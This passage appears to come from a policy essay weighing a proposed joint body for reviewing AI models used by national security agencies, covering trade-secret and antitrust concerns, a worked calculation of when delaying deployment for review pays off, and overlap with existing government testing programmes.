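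A failure catalogue is also a trade secret, because competitors could learn from it what a company has tried and where its product is weak. The law firm Ropes & Gray advises developers to look closely at the protections for the NSA's 30-day review before they take part, because the executive order mentions confidentiality and intellectual property but leaves the details to be negotiated. A joint assessment would require more than access to a model, so developers will want firmer terms. At a minimum, the body would need to store each company's records separately and keep competitors' employees away from them.

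Putting several developers on the same body raises antitrust concerns because they might exchange information about release dates or unreleased products. Ropes & Gray notes that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 may protect companies that share information about cyber threats if they follow its terms. A model that misreads a phone call is probably not a cyber threat under the Act. It would be safer for each developer to report only to the government. If the body then saw the same fault in several companies' models, it could issue a general warning without naming the companies.

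### The case against a new body

The Pentagon's strategy puts the main objection bluntly: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The embassy example shows when this is right. Suppose first that every missed warning is equally harmful. Analysts working alone miss 12 a year, the model used without a review misses 3.5, and the divided arrangement that the review recommends misses 2.5. If the agency waits *T* days for the review and then uses the model until day *L*, waiting is better only when:

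12T + 2.5(L − T) < 3.5L, or T < L/9.5

The review has to finish within 38 days for a model that the agency will use for a year, and within about six days for one that it will replace after 60 days. A review that first had to wait eight months for clearances would do more harm than good.

If a missed call is ten times as harmful as any other miss, the yearly losses become 17.4 for the analysts, 17.9 for the unreviewed model and 7.9 for the divided arrangement. The unreviewed model is then worse than no model, so waiting is better however long the review takes. Whether to delay therefore depends on the relative harm of different failures, which only the agency knows, and on where the model fails, which only testing can show. The calculation assumes that nobody would notice the problem with calls during use. It also assumes that the agency deploys the model for everything or not at all, although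 it could start with typed reports after a few days of tests and add the others later.

The second objection is that a joint body would duplicate existing work. The NSA already tests frontier models for cyber capability, the Commerce centre tests them for several national security risks, and NSPM-11 directs defence and intelligence officials to write standard test methods. Another body would ask the same developers for the same models and compete for the same few experts. Rosen and Covino would rather build on existing institutions, with the Director of National Intelligence's office collecting classified threat information and the Commerce centre collecting reports from industry.

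This is a strong argument against creating another general tester of AI models, but a weaker one against joint assessment, because none of those programmes publicly requires anyone to match a developer's failure records to an agency's losses. That task may not need a new institution, however. The team in the embassy example had cleared engineers, analysts, a set of tests and an official willing to sign, and an agency could require all of these in its next contract with a developer. Such a team would lack the independence of a statutory board, and the Barrier Removal Board could presumably waive the requirement.
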